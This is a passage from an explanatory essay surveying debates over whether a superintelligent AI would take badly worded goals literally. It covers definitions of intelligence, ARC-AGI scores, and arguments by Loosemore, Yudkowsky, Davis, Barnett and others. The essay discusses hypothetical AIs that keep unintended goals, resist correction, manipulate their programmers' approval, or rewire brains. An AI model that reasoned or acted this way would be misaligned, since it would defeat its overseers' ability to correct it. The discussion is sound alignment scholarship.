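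As with Pinker's definition, being right about what "intelligence" means would not make anyone safer. To show that such a machine would not drug everyone, Loosemore needs an argument about how it would work. He offers one that does not depend on the definition, arguing that a machine aware of its own fallibility would not stick to a conclusion that its programmers were protesting against.

### Prediction and steering

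Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, are not strict about how the word "intelligence" is used. "Words are just words," they write in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other energy into motion. Similarly, they call anything that does the work of intelligence intelligent, and they divide that work into prediction and steering. Steering means bringing about one outcome rather than another.

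*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, defines intelligence by what a system can do, because that is what would affect us. It points out that someone caught in a forest fire burns whether or not they understand the chemistry.

Prediction has an objective standard. Suppose a system thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. If we score it by the probability it gave to whatever turns out to be true, it does best by exaggerating. Claiming to be certain scores 0.8 on average, while reporting 80% scores only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If we use the logarithm of the probability instead, the system does best by reporting 80%, because a claim of certainty that turns out to be wrong carries an infinite penalty. All predictions are checked against the same reality, so two good predictors with the same information will tend to agree.

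Steering has no such standard for which outcomes to pursue. Generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes resources or behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. Evidence can show that the probabilities are wrong, but not that the utility function is.

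On this account, AI systems will get better at predicting what the person who asked for an end to climate change would object to, because that is a fact about the world like any other. Whether they respect the objection depends on which outcomes they steer toward. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore agree with Mitchell that a superintelligence would understand us and still expect a disaster.

Their argument about prediction needs two qualifications. First, a system only gets better at predicting what its work requires it to predict. Stockfish, the chess program they use as an example of steering, plays better than any human without modeling its opponents' wishes. Second, wishes can't be observed directly, so a system that learns by predicting what people write will learn to predict their writing even when it fails to say what they want. Neither qualification weakens the argument much in the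 climate case, where a system would have to deal with people and would observe how they react.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that one could avoid the problem by building a superhuman system that only predicts, because predicting well requires steering. A good predictor has to design experiments, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and decide what to think about next.

Hernandez-Orallo (2017), in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included*, drew a more hopeful conclusion from a similar starting point. Hernandez-Orallo, who studies how to measure intelligence in humans, animals and machines, considered familiar worries, including a system that takes its goal literally and a robot that cooks the family pet. He argued that foreseeing consequences and learning what others value both take intelligence, so the machines to fear in the short term are the "supersilly" ones.

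This works for the literal-minded system if it is trying to do what people want, since it needs only to understand them better. But other systems on his list, such as one that stops its designers from changing its goals or one that drugs people so that they look happy, would get better at these things if they were more intelligent. Hernandez-Orallo himself adds that we should be wary of truly intelligent systems in the longer term.

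### Learning efficiently

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results. They say that even a gigantic table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked in a wide enough range of environments. The AI researcher François Chollet disagrees. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is only what intelligence produces, and that developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system uses what it starts with and what it has experienced to gain new skills. The measure applies only to a stated range of tasks and has to allow for how different the new tasks are from the old ones.

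Two assistants could become equally good at interpreting an employer's vague requests, one after a week of conversations and the other after learning from the records of a billion. They would have the same common sense about requests, but under Chollet's definition the first would be far more intelligent. The definition also allows for a brilliant learner that has never dealt with people and so has no idea yet what they want. Language models resemble the second assistant. They learned their common sense from an enormous amount of text, so by Chollet's standard it is good evidence of skill but weak evidence of intelligence.

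Some common sense comes in at the start. To compare humans and machines fairly, Chollet wants tests that assume only the knowledge that humans are born with. He takes the list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge:

- Objects hold together, continue to exist, and don't affect each other at a distance.
- Some objects are agents, which have intentions and pursue goals efficiently.
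- Small numbers of things can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

A test of this kind assumes these rather than measuring them, so a system that lacks them is at a disadvantage. Chollet excludes everything people learn later, including language, arrows, and concepts like "cat" and "dog". This leaves out nearly everything the climate case depends on. A test-taker needs to know that agents have goals, but not that people want food, hospitals and grandchildren.

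Chollet also rejects a universal scale of intelligence. Humans are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but people asked to find the *longest* route did worse than a very simple rule of thumb. Chollet takes this as a sign that our intelligence is adapted to problems like finding our way around. He compares intelligence to physical fitness, since even a very fit person can't function on Venus. He therefore thinks we should measure AI against humans, on tasks that matter to humans. Although his definition leaves out most common sense, it uses humans as its reference point, as Hendrycks and colleagues' definition does.

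### Where the ARC tests stand

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests put the definition into practice. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24.03% of the private puzzles in the second version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the 2026 results, published on 4 December, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

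The third version, ARC-AGI-3, in which players get no instructions, came out in March 2026. Humans solved all 135 of its games. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a good first-time human player, and the ratio is squared. If the human needs 10 actions and the system needs 100, the system gets 1% for that level and not 10%. Scores rose very quickly:

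| When | System | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of the leading models at launch | 0.37% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, with a special test set-up | 100% |

The September figure is from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which used the organisation's standard set-up. The set-up greatly affects scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that grew too long.

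These scores only partly measure what Chollet defined. They count actions inside the game but not the training that came before it, so a developer can still raise a model's score to some extent through training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle and not general intelligence. There is some evidence for this. Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

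Even so, a rise from under 1% to 100% in nine months is hard to explain by practice alone, and the best systems now clearly learn new rules quickly. If that ability extends to learning about people, which the ARC tests don't test for, these systems should also quickly learn what a particular person wants.

### Strange intelligence

GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8% on games that untrained people could solve. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel expect AI to keep showing such uneven abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence is far better than humans at some things and far worse at others, and even within one field it can combine brilliant insights with mistakes that hardly any human would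 make.

They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and they consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. But they deny that anyone can turn this into a single number without making arbitrary choices, because there is no correct list of goals and environments or correct way to weight them. Leike and Hutter's proofs support this claim.

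So one absurd mistake, such as an image classifier taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a being immune to them, and we don't conclude that people are stupid. A brilliant result in one area also doesn't show that a system is competent in others.

In humans, the ability to carry out a complicated plan and the ability to understand a request usually go together. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's account, we have no grounds to infer one from the other in a machine, so we would have to test whether it understands requests. Pinker's doubts about a single scale of intelligence suggest the same conclusion.

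The account doesn't show that common sense will be one of the gaps. GPT-4 got full marks for common sense on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which suggests that it may even be easy for language models. Particular gaps can also close quickly, or turn out to depend partly on settings, as the gap between mathematics and puzzle games did.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think an AI with uneven abilities is much more likely than one that outperforms us in virtually all intellectual tasks. Their point about weights does not establish this. If a system did better than humans at every task we care about, it would rank above us whatever weights we chose. The restriction to tasks we care about is essential because Leike and Hutter also proved that, across all computable environments, no agent can do at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. Some environment always rewards exactly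 what the other agent does. But people who fear superintelligence don't need to assume it would win in environments like that.

### The definitions compared

In this table, "requires" means a system without common sense would not count as intelligent, or would not get full marks. "Makes it useful" means common sense raises a system's intelligence only where it helps with the system's goals.

| Definition | What counts as intelligence | Common sense |
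|---|---|---|
| Gottfredson | Reasoning, learning and making sense of one's surroundings | Requires it, though it is unclear whether this includes grasping requests |
| Pinker | Working out what people intend and weighing several goals | Requires it |
| Mitchell | Human-like understanding, including of incomplete instructions | Requires it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities | Requires it for a full score, but gives it only 2 points out of 100 |
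| Legg and Hutter | Collecting reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | Makes it useful; how useful depends on the reference machine |
| Yampolskiy, for AGI | Being able to learn anything that any other agent can learn | Requires the ability to learn it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Predicting and steering | Makes it useful |
| Chollet | Acquiring new skills efficiently | Assumes a little of it at the start and is silent on the rest |
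| Chilson and Schwitzgebel | Achieving many kinds of goals in many environments by using information | Makes it useful |

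## Whether a very capable machine could take its instructions literally

None of these definitions settles whether a machine powerful enough to be dangerous could pursue a badly worded goal literally. Computer scientists have argued about this since 2006, and language models have added a new point of disagreement.

### Tiny smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed superintelligent machines that would value human happiness. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described how this might go wrong. Suppose engineers train a neural network to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones, and then build a superintelligence that tries to produce whatever the network classifies as a smile. The training examples include no smiley faces made of a few molecules, and the network might classify one as a smile. The machine would seem to work well during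 development, when it could only make people smile in ordinary ways, but once it had the power, it would fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

Hibbard replied, in a passage Loosemore quotes, that Yudkowsky assumed an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face".

Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that people who find the story absurd are imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent that reads its code as instructions and corrects the programmer's mistakes. But running the code is what creates the agent, so there is no earlier agent to interpret it.

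The machine in the story uses its knowledge of the world to predict the results of its plans, and a network to score those results. It may know everything about faces, and if someone asked it whether a molecular smiley was a person, it would say no. But it chooses plans by their score, and the network gives molecular smileys a high one. Filling the galaxy with them would produce far more smiling faces than making all of the roughly 8 billion living people smile.

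Hibbard's objection does hold for a machine built differently. If the machine scored results using its own best understanding of what a happy person is, learning about people would improve its scoring as well as its predictions. It would presumably stop confusing people with smileys long before it could control a galaxy. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether the machine's scoring would improve along with its other abilities, which depends on how engineers build it.

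Yudkowsky also argued that even a network that never mistook a drawing or a doll for a person would reward the machine for turning all available matter into smiling human faces, because a smile is only a proxy for happiness. Hibbard later changed his mind about his 2001 proposal.

### "Do what I mean"

If a machine doesn't automatically interpret its code as its programmers meant it, perhaps they could program it to do so. Loosemore suggests "checking code" that would compare the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but he didn't trust it to solve the problem. He compared it to the instruction "Do What I Mean", or DWIM, the name of the command on Mitchell's old computer. Programmers can get the code for this instruction wrong too. If it tells the machine to maximise their satisfaction with the code, the machine might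 achieve more by rewiring their brains than by making any change to the code.

Loosemore finds this odd. If the machine is supposed to ask the programmers before it acts, why did it rewire their brains before asking?

He is right if the check prevents the machine from acting until the programmers approve its plan. Rewiring their brains is an action, so it needs their approval, and they will refuse. Yudkowsky's objection applies to a machine whose goal is to get as much approval as possible. An engineer might describe either machine as one that "checks with the programmers", although the two would behave very differently.

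Even a machine that can't act without approval could cause trouble, since asking a question also affects people. If it seeks approval and has learned which wordings tend to get it, it can describe its plan in those words. The programmers would therefore want it to seek *informed* approval, and would then have to define "informed" in code.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* considers an AI that carries out limited tasks on request, and counts its ability to question the user before and during a task as an advantage. This helps only if the system recognises an ambiguity. The instruction "Stop climate change" omits a condition that nobody would think to mention, but it isn't especially ambiguous. A system could still predict that the user would object to its plan, but its designers would have to make it treat a predicted objection as a reason to stop and ask.

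### Loosemore's argument

Loosemore's 2014 paper makes a longer case against what he calls the Maverick Nanny, a machine that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He quotes a MIRI document by Luke Muehlhauser, in which a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness finds it easiest to rewire people so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says that if a person seriously proposed this, most of us would question their sanity. He sees a glaring inconsistency in a machine that is intelligent enough to be unstoppable but believes that benevolence might mean doing something violent to people against their will.

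In his view, people find such stories plausible because they have one type of design in mind, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". Such a system represents knowledge as symbols with definite meanings, which it combines into statements that have some degree of truth. Its goals are statements of the same kind. It calculates which plan has the highest expected utility and carries it out, so its behavior can depend entirely on how someone worded a single goal.

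Loosemore contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements, often with no clear meaning of their own, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. When someone reads a smudged word, the shapes of the letters, the neighbouring words and the topic all help identify it, but none is enough alone. A machine of this kind would treat its goals the same way. Its idea of happiness would be linked to consent, variety, friendship and much else, and the dopamine drip would conflict with most of them. Loosemore points out that nobody has built a logical AI that works at anywhere near the human level, whereas about seven billion people are swarm relaxation intelligences.

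He then accuses the other side of assuming a "doctrine of logical infallibility", under which a machine that has reached a conclusion never reconsiders it in the light of context. But a superintelligence would know several things about itself:

- Some of its abstract symbols don't correspond clearly to anything in the world.
- New information can overturn what it now believes.
- Its probabilities may contain errors.
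- Changes to its reasoning software may have had unexpected effects.
- It has to cut its searches short, and its conclusion may depend on where it stopped.

Loosemore imagines the programmers reminding the Nanny that its reasoning can go wrong, and telling it that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example. He thinks the Nanny would have to reply "I don't care" for the story to make sense.

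In his view, no coherent mind could tolerate this contradiction between what it knows about its own fallibility and how it behaves. The machine would notice the problem and redesign itself to take in as much context as possible, turning itself into a swarm relaxation system and putting the checking code somewhere secure. He concludes that even the worst-designed logical AI would never become a Maverick Nanny.

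He also rejects the charge that he is treating the machine as if it were human. He says he only needs to assume that it is logically consistent, not that it shares our values.

### Being wrong about the world and having the wrong goal

The argument depends on the step from "my reasoning might be wrong" to "I should drop this plan". Whether that step follows depends on what the machine is trying to achieve.

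One Nanny might aim to produce strong pleasure signals in human brains, and another to produce whatever its programmers meant by "happiness". If each values a success at 100, a failure at −1,000 and doing nothing at 0, and each starts out 95% sure that the drip would achieve its goal, then the expected value of the drip is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45 for both. Both would therefore plan to use the drip, and the programmers would then protest.

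| What the Nanny aims at | Confidence in the drip before the protest | Confidence after it | Expected value after it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure signals | 95% | 95% | 45 | Goes ahead |
| What the programmers meant | 95% | 1% | −989 | Stops |

Both Nannies accept that they are fallible, and both listen to the protest. For the Nanny that aims at what the programmers meant, the protest is excellent evidence that the drip would be a failure. It is no evidence of failure for the Nanny that aims at pleasure signals, because nobody disputes that the drip would produce them. This second Nanny can say "I don't care" without claiming to be infallible, and it can even agree that its programmers made a mistake when they chose its goal.

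In the speech he writes for the programmers, Loosemore conflates errors in the machine's reasoning with errors in its design. The Nanny makes a mistake by its own standards if it miscalculates a dose, but the mistake is the programmers' if they gave it the wrong goal.

The prediction that the machine would repair itself has the same weakness. A Nanny that aims at pleasure signals has a good reason to fix its faulty reasoning, which leads to fewer signals. It also has a reason to keep its goal, because a version of itself that cared about consent would put fewer people on the drip. Repairing itself would probably make it better at carrying out the plan.

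Loosemore has also argued that a machine so confused about human pleasure would be confused about everything else, and would never have become powerful. This is convincing if the machine is confused, since false beliefs tend to make plans fail. But having a goal its designers didn't intend wouldn't make a machine's plans fail, so its success at physics and politics would tell us little about its goal.

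Loosemore's ideas about design have held up better. He noted that swarm relaxation was closer to neural networks than to formal logic, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks, in which many weak associations shape each answer. His argument also works for a machine that aims at what its programmers meant. But soft constraints don't guarantee good behaviour. The seven billion human swarm intelligences include murderers and people who have started wars. A network could learn that people care about consent and still give consent little weight when it chooses what to do.

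### How much a wish leaves out

Someone who wants the Nanny to have the right goal still has to specify it. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* explains why this is difficult, using an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. This mindless device contains a small time machine that keeps resetting time until the outcome its user specified occurs, by whatever means.

Suppose your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have a device that can make some futures more likely than others. The device doesn't understand English, so you point it at her photograph and set it to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The device also has a Regret Button, and it steers strongly away from futures in which you press that button. You reach for the button, but a burning beam falls on you before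 you can press it.

If you forbid explosions, your mother falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. You can keep adding exceptions, but you also care whether she is burned, whether the rescue traumatises her, and whether the family dog survives. You would probably accept the dog's death to save her, but not another person's. Yudkowsky thinks a finite description could cover all these judgements, but it would not be short. He measures its length by the shortest program that would produce it, as Legg and Hutter do for the complexity of an environment. He concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

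This conclusion applies only to powerful wish-granters. A one-word request to a lift is safe because the lift can do very little. A firefighter can do much more, but "Get my mother out!" is safe to shout because the firefighter already shares most of your judgements.

The Outcome Pump doesn't understand anything, so it can't misunderstand its user. In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble predicting human values. He wrote that the essay is about how complex human values are. Their complexity matters because it determines how much one would have to get a superintelligence to *want*.

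### Borrowing the judgement of admirable people

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) and disputed the book's claim that giving a computer an ethical point of view is especially hard. Bostrom had written that definitions of moral terms must ultimately come down to things like machine operations and memory addresses. Davis replies that the same is true of computer vision, which Bostrom assumes people will solve.

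Davis also argues that a dangerous AI would have to understand morality. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be extremely good at manipulating people, and Davis points out that a manipulator who seems completely amoral is at a great disadvantage. He writes that if the AI can understand human morality, it is hard to see what technical difficulty there would be in getting the AI to follow it.

Davis proposes choosing some admirable dead people and telling the AI, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The AI would know about them from their biographies. They have to be dead because otherwise, Davis says, Bostrom would predict that the AI will manipulate their preferences. He offers the rule only as a minimum standard that would stop an AI from exterminating or enslaving us, and he accepts that nobody could use it until an AI understands people very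 well.

The rule handles the climate case well, since hardly any admirable person would have approved of removing humanity. It also avoids the long list of exceptions that Yudkowsky's wish needs, because it refers to people who would have recognised the exceptions when they saw them. Outdated prejudices among the dead would mostly make the AI too cautious. A more serious difficulty is that many future plans would involve things the dead had never heard of, so their imagined verdict could depend on how the AI described the plan to them.

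In response to Davis's point about manipulation, MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as someone can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. Davis's own example supports this, since the skilled manipulator he describes understands other people's morals and uses those morals against them.

MIRI also rejects the comparison with vision. If engineers built a generally intelligent system that couldn't see, they could ask it to work out computer vision and easily check its progress. Progress in ethics is much harder to check because people disagree about the answers, and a system that gets ethics wrong doesn't necessarily become less powerful.

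Programmers might try to borrow someone's judgement, for example by having an AI do what Gandhi would have wanted. If they write this into the code before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves, and may do it badly. If they wait until the AI is intelligent enough to define these terms, they can trust its answer only if they already have safeguards that work.

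Davis was largely right that machines would come to understand ordinary morality fairly easily. GPT-4 passed the test of common-sense moral judgement used by Hendrycks and colleagues while it still lacked most of the other abilities they measured. MIRI was right that understanding morality doesn't by itself make a machine moral. But its argument about Gandhi covers what programmers could do before the AI is intelligent and after it is too intelligent to trust, but not in the period between.

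### Understanding that comes too late

Rob Bensinger of MIRI focused on timing in his 2013 essay "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He assumed that people would write a fairly simple "seed" program, which would then improve itself until it was superintelligent. They would have to give the seed its goal at the start, when neither they nor the program understood human values in enough detail. That imperfect understanding would still determine what the machine did "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values".

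Bensinger considers telling the seed AI to replace its goal with a better one once it is smart enough to know what "friendly" means. But the programmers would have to code that instruction too, which means specifying what counts as friendly. The seed AI would then change itself to fit their specification, including any errors in it.

Bensinger's genie is, if anything, too faithful to its goal, as Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. The genie doesn't care about the intention behind the goal. The essay's title misleadingly suggests that the genie is disobedient.

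This is a good answer to the claim that a superintelligence would necessarily correct its own goal. However, it depends on the assumption that people will give a seed AI a fixed goal before it learns much, and that it will then improve too quickly for anyone to step in. Language models, by contrast, learn about people first, and developers train them to follow instructions afterwards.

### What language models changed

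Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that this difference should make MIRI more optimistic. His claim concerns what MIRI called the value identification problem, which is to produce an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. He doesn't say that MIRI expected AI systems to be unable to understand human values. An AI that merely understands our values might be no use to a designer, because it might lie about them or say nothing. But GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when asked whether an outcome is good. Barnett expected that developers could soon use a later model's answers as a "human value function" about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.

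Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Soares to show that MIRI had thought this would be hard. The talk discusses the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and explained that Mickey's goal had left out other things he cared about. Barnett didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail badly at a task like that.

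Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that accurate prediction is straightforward in theory, but shaping what a machine prefers is hard. The complexity of human wishes makes this harder because what has to go into the machine's preferences is large and intricate.

One commenter restated Barnett's point in terms of message length. A complete description of human values may be enormous, but "call GPT and ask it what's good" is very short. Someone objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others answered that a stranger would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and share everything it knows.

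A model that judges plans as reliably as an ordinary person may still not be enough if the AI searches for plans that the model scores highly. If the model wrongly approves one in every 10,000 terrible plans, and the AI considers a million of them, the model will approve about 100. If any of these scores higher than every good plan, the AI will choose a terrible plan. A molecular smiley is an example of such a mistake. The danger is smaller if the AI proposes only a few plans of the kind that people would think of, as chatbots mostly do.

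The argument about who predicted what is harder to settle than either side suggests. Barnett quotes a 2017 MIRI research agenda that supports both sides. It says that a system must be built to pursue the intended goals as well as figure them out, which is what Yudkowsky says MIRI always believed. It also says that writing out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form is implausible even for simple tasks, and Barnett can fairly reply that language models have made this much easier. In 2010, Yudkowsky also praised someone else's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", but language models came to understand English sentences long before any machine could control the Earth.

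### Whether today's models care

Barnett also points out that GPT-4 not only judges outcomes but generally does what people mean, even when they say something slightly different. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. If "caring" refers to something that never shows in behaviour, it is unclear what evidence could count for or against it.

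Vojta Kovarik, who sides with MIRI about the history, accepts that current language models care about our preferences. He thinks the hard part is making *powerful* systems care robustly, which means caring in unfamiliar situations and under much stronger pressure to get results, without also caring about other things. He said he would change his mind if there were a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs. This reply is more useful than repeating that models don't care, because people can test it.

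Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that we may learn little about a strong system from good behaviour in a weak one. He imagined an AI with the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can only do this by pleasing the sponsor in the ordinary way. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. The AI doesn't have to deceive anyone at the start, because its goal stays the same and only its options change.

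We would expect today's models to behave helpfully if developers had given them the right goals, but also if the models' goals were close to right and they lacked the opportunity to do anything extreme. Their helpful behaviour should still make us somewhat more optimistic, because if models had been obviously literal-minded or hostile from the start, pessimists would reasonably have counted that as evidence for their view.

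### Setting the goal partway through training

In *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, Seth Herd discusses the period that MIRI's argument about Gandhi leaves out. He thinks researchers ignored it because they expected an AI to improve suddenly and unpredictably, which would make it madness to let the AI learn anything before giving it a goal. Neural networks have improved more steadily, at least below the human level, so he proposes pausing their training to set their goals.

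Besides training on people's ratings, he describes two ways of using what a partly trained system understands. In one, developers could build an agent around a language model and give it goals in ordinary language, such as "do what Sam Altman wants, and make the world a better place". A sufficiently intelligent agent would interpret the words with all their usual associations. This is close to a "do what I mean" command, except that the system already knows a good deal about what people mean before it receives the command.

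The other method, from the AI researcher Steve Byrnes, is for systems with a separate part, called a critic, that evaluates the system's thoughts and plans. Developers would get the system to think about human flourishing, record which internal units activate, and adjust the critic so it values whatever activates those units. The system would then pursue its own concept of human flourishing as a final goal.

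Either method would replace the smiling-face machine's separate network with the machine's own concept of a happy person. Hibbard's objection works under that design. However, the critic might attach value to the wrong concept, since units that are active when a system thinks about flourishing may also be active when it thinks about people *talking* about flourishing. Herd himself calls the result loose and says that new circumstances, or changes the system makes to itself, could still undo it.

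One of MIRI's sympathisers objected that we should want a superintelligence to value something like "corrigibility", which roughly means letting people correct it or turn it off, rather than flourishing or everyday morality. The sympathiser argued that corrigibility isn't part of everyday human life, so a model won't have learned it from human writing. Another commenter answered that people do write about such ideas, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people say. The answer seems right that a model can learn the concept, but it doesn't show that a model would apply it correctly in situations that nobody has written about.

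### The argument since 2025

On the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025, the host asked Soares why people shouldn't take hope from chatbots that mostly seem to be trying to help. Soares answered with an analogy to human evolution. MIRI's 2017 agenda gives a version of it, in which people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't suddenly find contraception abhorrent. They know what evolution selected for, but they don't make it their own goal.

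The analogy shows that understanding where one's desires came from needn't change them, but it is weaker as a prediction about language models. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors desire reproductive fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model already has concepts of instructions and intentions when developers begin training it to be helpful. But developers reward what a model does, and it might do the same things whether its goal is to help or to get good ratings. Lawfare's review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares concludes that they don't, and perhaps can't, settle how hard it is to give an AI the right goals.

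Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes how an AI agent asked for coffee might buy a coffee plantation or order a cup for delivery in three weeks. A friend might also get the request wrong and bring hot coffee instead of iced, and such mistakes are more likely the less alike two people are in age, culture and background. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* compares AI agents' failures to old stories like that of Tithonus, who received immortality without youth and withered but couldn't die.

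The coffee plantation is an imaginary example, so it isn't evidence that agents make such mistakes often. But Barnett's optimism was based mainly on how models respond in conversation, where a person reads the answer before anything happens. An agent that spends money or sends orders has many more ways to satisfy the words of a request, and people may not notice an odd choice until the agent has acted on it.

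### What each side has conceded

Loosemore no longer needs to claim that a machine would automatically do what its makers mean. According to Herd, he has said that it wouldn't, but that a machine could reasonably plausibly be programmed to infer people's intentions and to check with them when it might violate those intentions. Davis accepts that a general AI could be dangerous and has no objection to rules that would stop research well short of human intelligence.

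On MIRI's side, Bensinger admits that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to become so good with language before it could match humans in science generally, and that this has changed some of their views. But he denies that AI's skill with language solves a major part of the problem. The commenter who raised corrigibility calls the central role of language models a small reason for optimism, because a system might do its thinking in sentences that people can read, but considers deep learning as a whole a huge reason for pessimism, because it is so hard to see how neural networks work. In its reply to Davis, MIRI also calls his use of dead people interesting and notes that Bostrom had likewise wanted an AI's values to refer to something fixed at a particular time, but warns of loopholes.

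Barnett grants that getting an AI to care about human values is a separate problem, and that GPT-4 may not care about them. A year later, he stood by his main argument but said he had worded it carelessly and so led people to misread him. He restated it as a claim about behaviour. People used to imagine AI systems that follow a flawed goal to its logical extreme, he said, but current language models usually do what the user meant.

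Hardly anyone in the dispute now says that a superintelligence would fail to understand an instruction like "stop climate change", or that understanding it would be enough to make the machine safe. Participants still disagree about whether the methods that make today's models helpful will keep working on systems that are much more capable and have far more freedom to act.

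## Whether the argument for catastrophic risk uses two senses of intelligence

The replies to Loosemore and Davis assume that a machine can be extremely capable and still have a goal that its makers would hate. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that anyone has shown this. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual argument like this:

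1. People could realistically build a superintelligence, and it would escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Therefore, superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" accepts both premises of the argument when they are read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise, that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, requires general intelligence. The second, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, requires instrumental intelligence. An argument is invalid if a word it relies on changes meaning between the premises.

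### Bostrom's two definitions

The charge rests on two passages by Bostrom. In his 2014 book, he defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest", which presumably include ethics. But when he presented the orthogonality thesis in 2012, he used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Müller and Cannon add that it doesn't help to treat instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence, because the thesis would then hold only for that part.

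However, one can state the argument without using the word "intelligence" at all:

1. People could build a machine that outperforms humans at virtually every mental task, and they might fail to control it.
2. Such a machine could have a final goal that conflicts with human survival.
3. Therefore, building one would put humanity at risk.

No word changes its meaning here. The first premise is also easier to accept with "might" instead of "would", and "might" is enough for a risk. The second premise still needs support, and Müller and Cannon are right that Bostrom's definition of intelligence can't provide it. If a machine is better than we are at ethics as well as engineering, we need a separate reason to think it could keep a terrible goal.

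### Using one sense throughout

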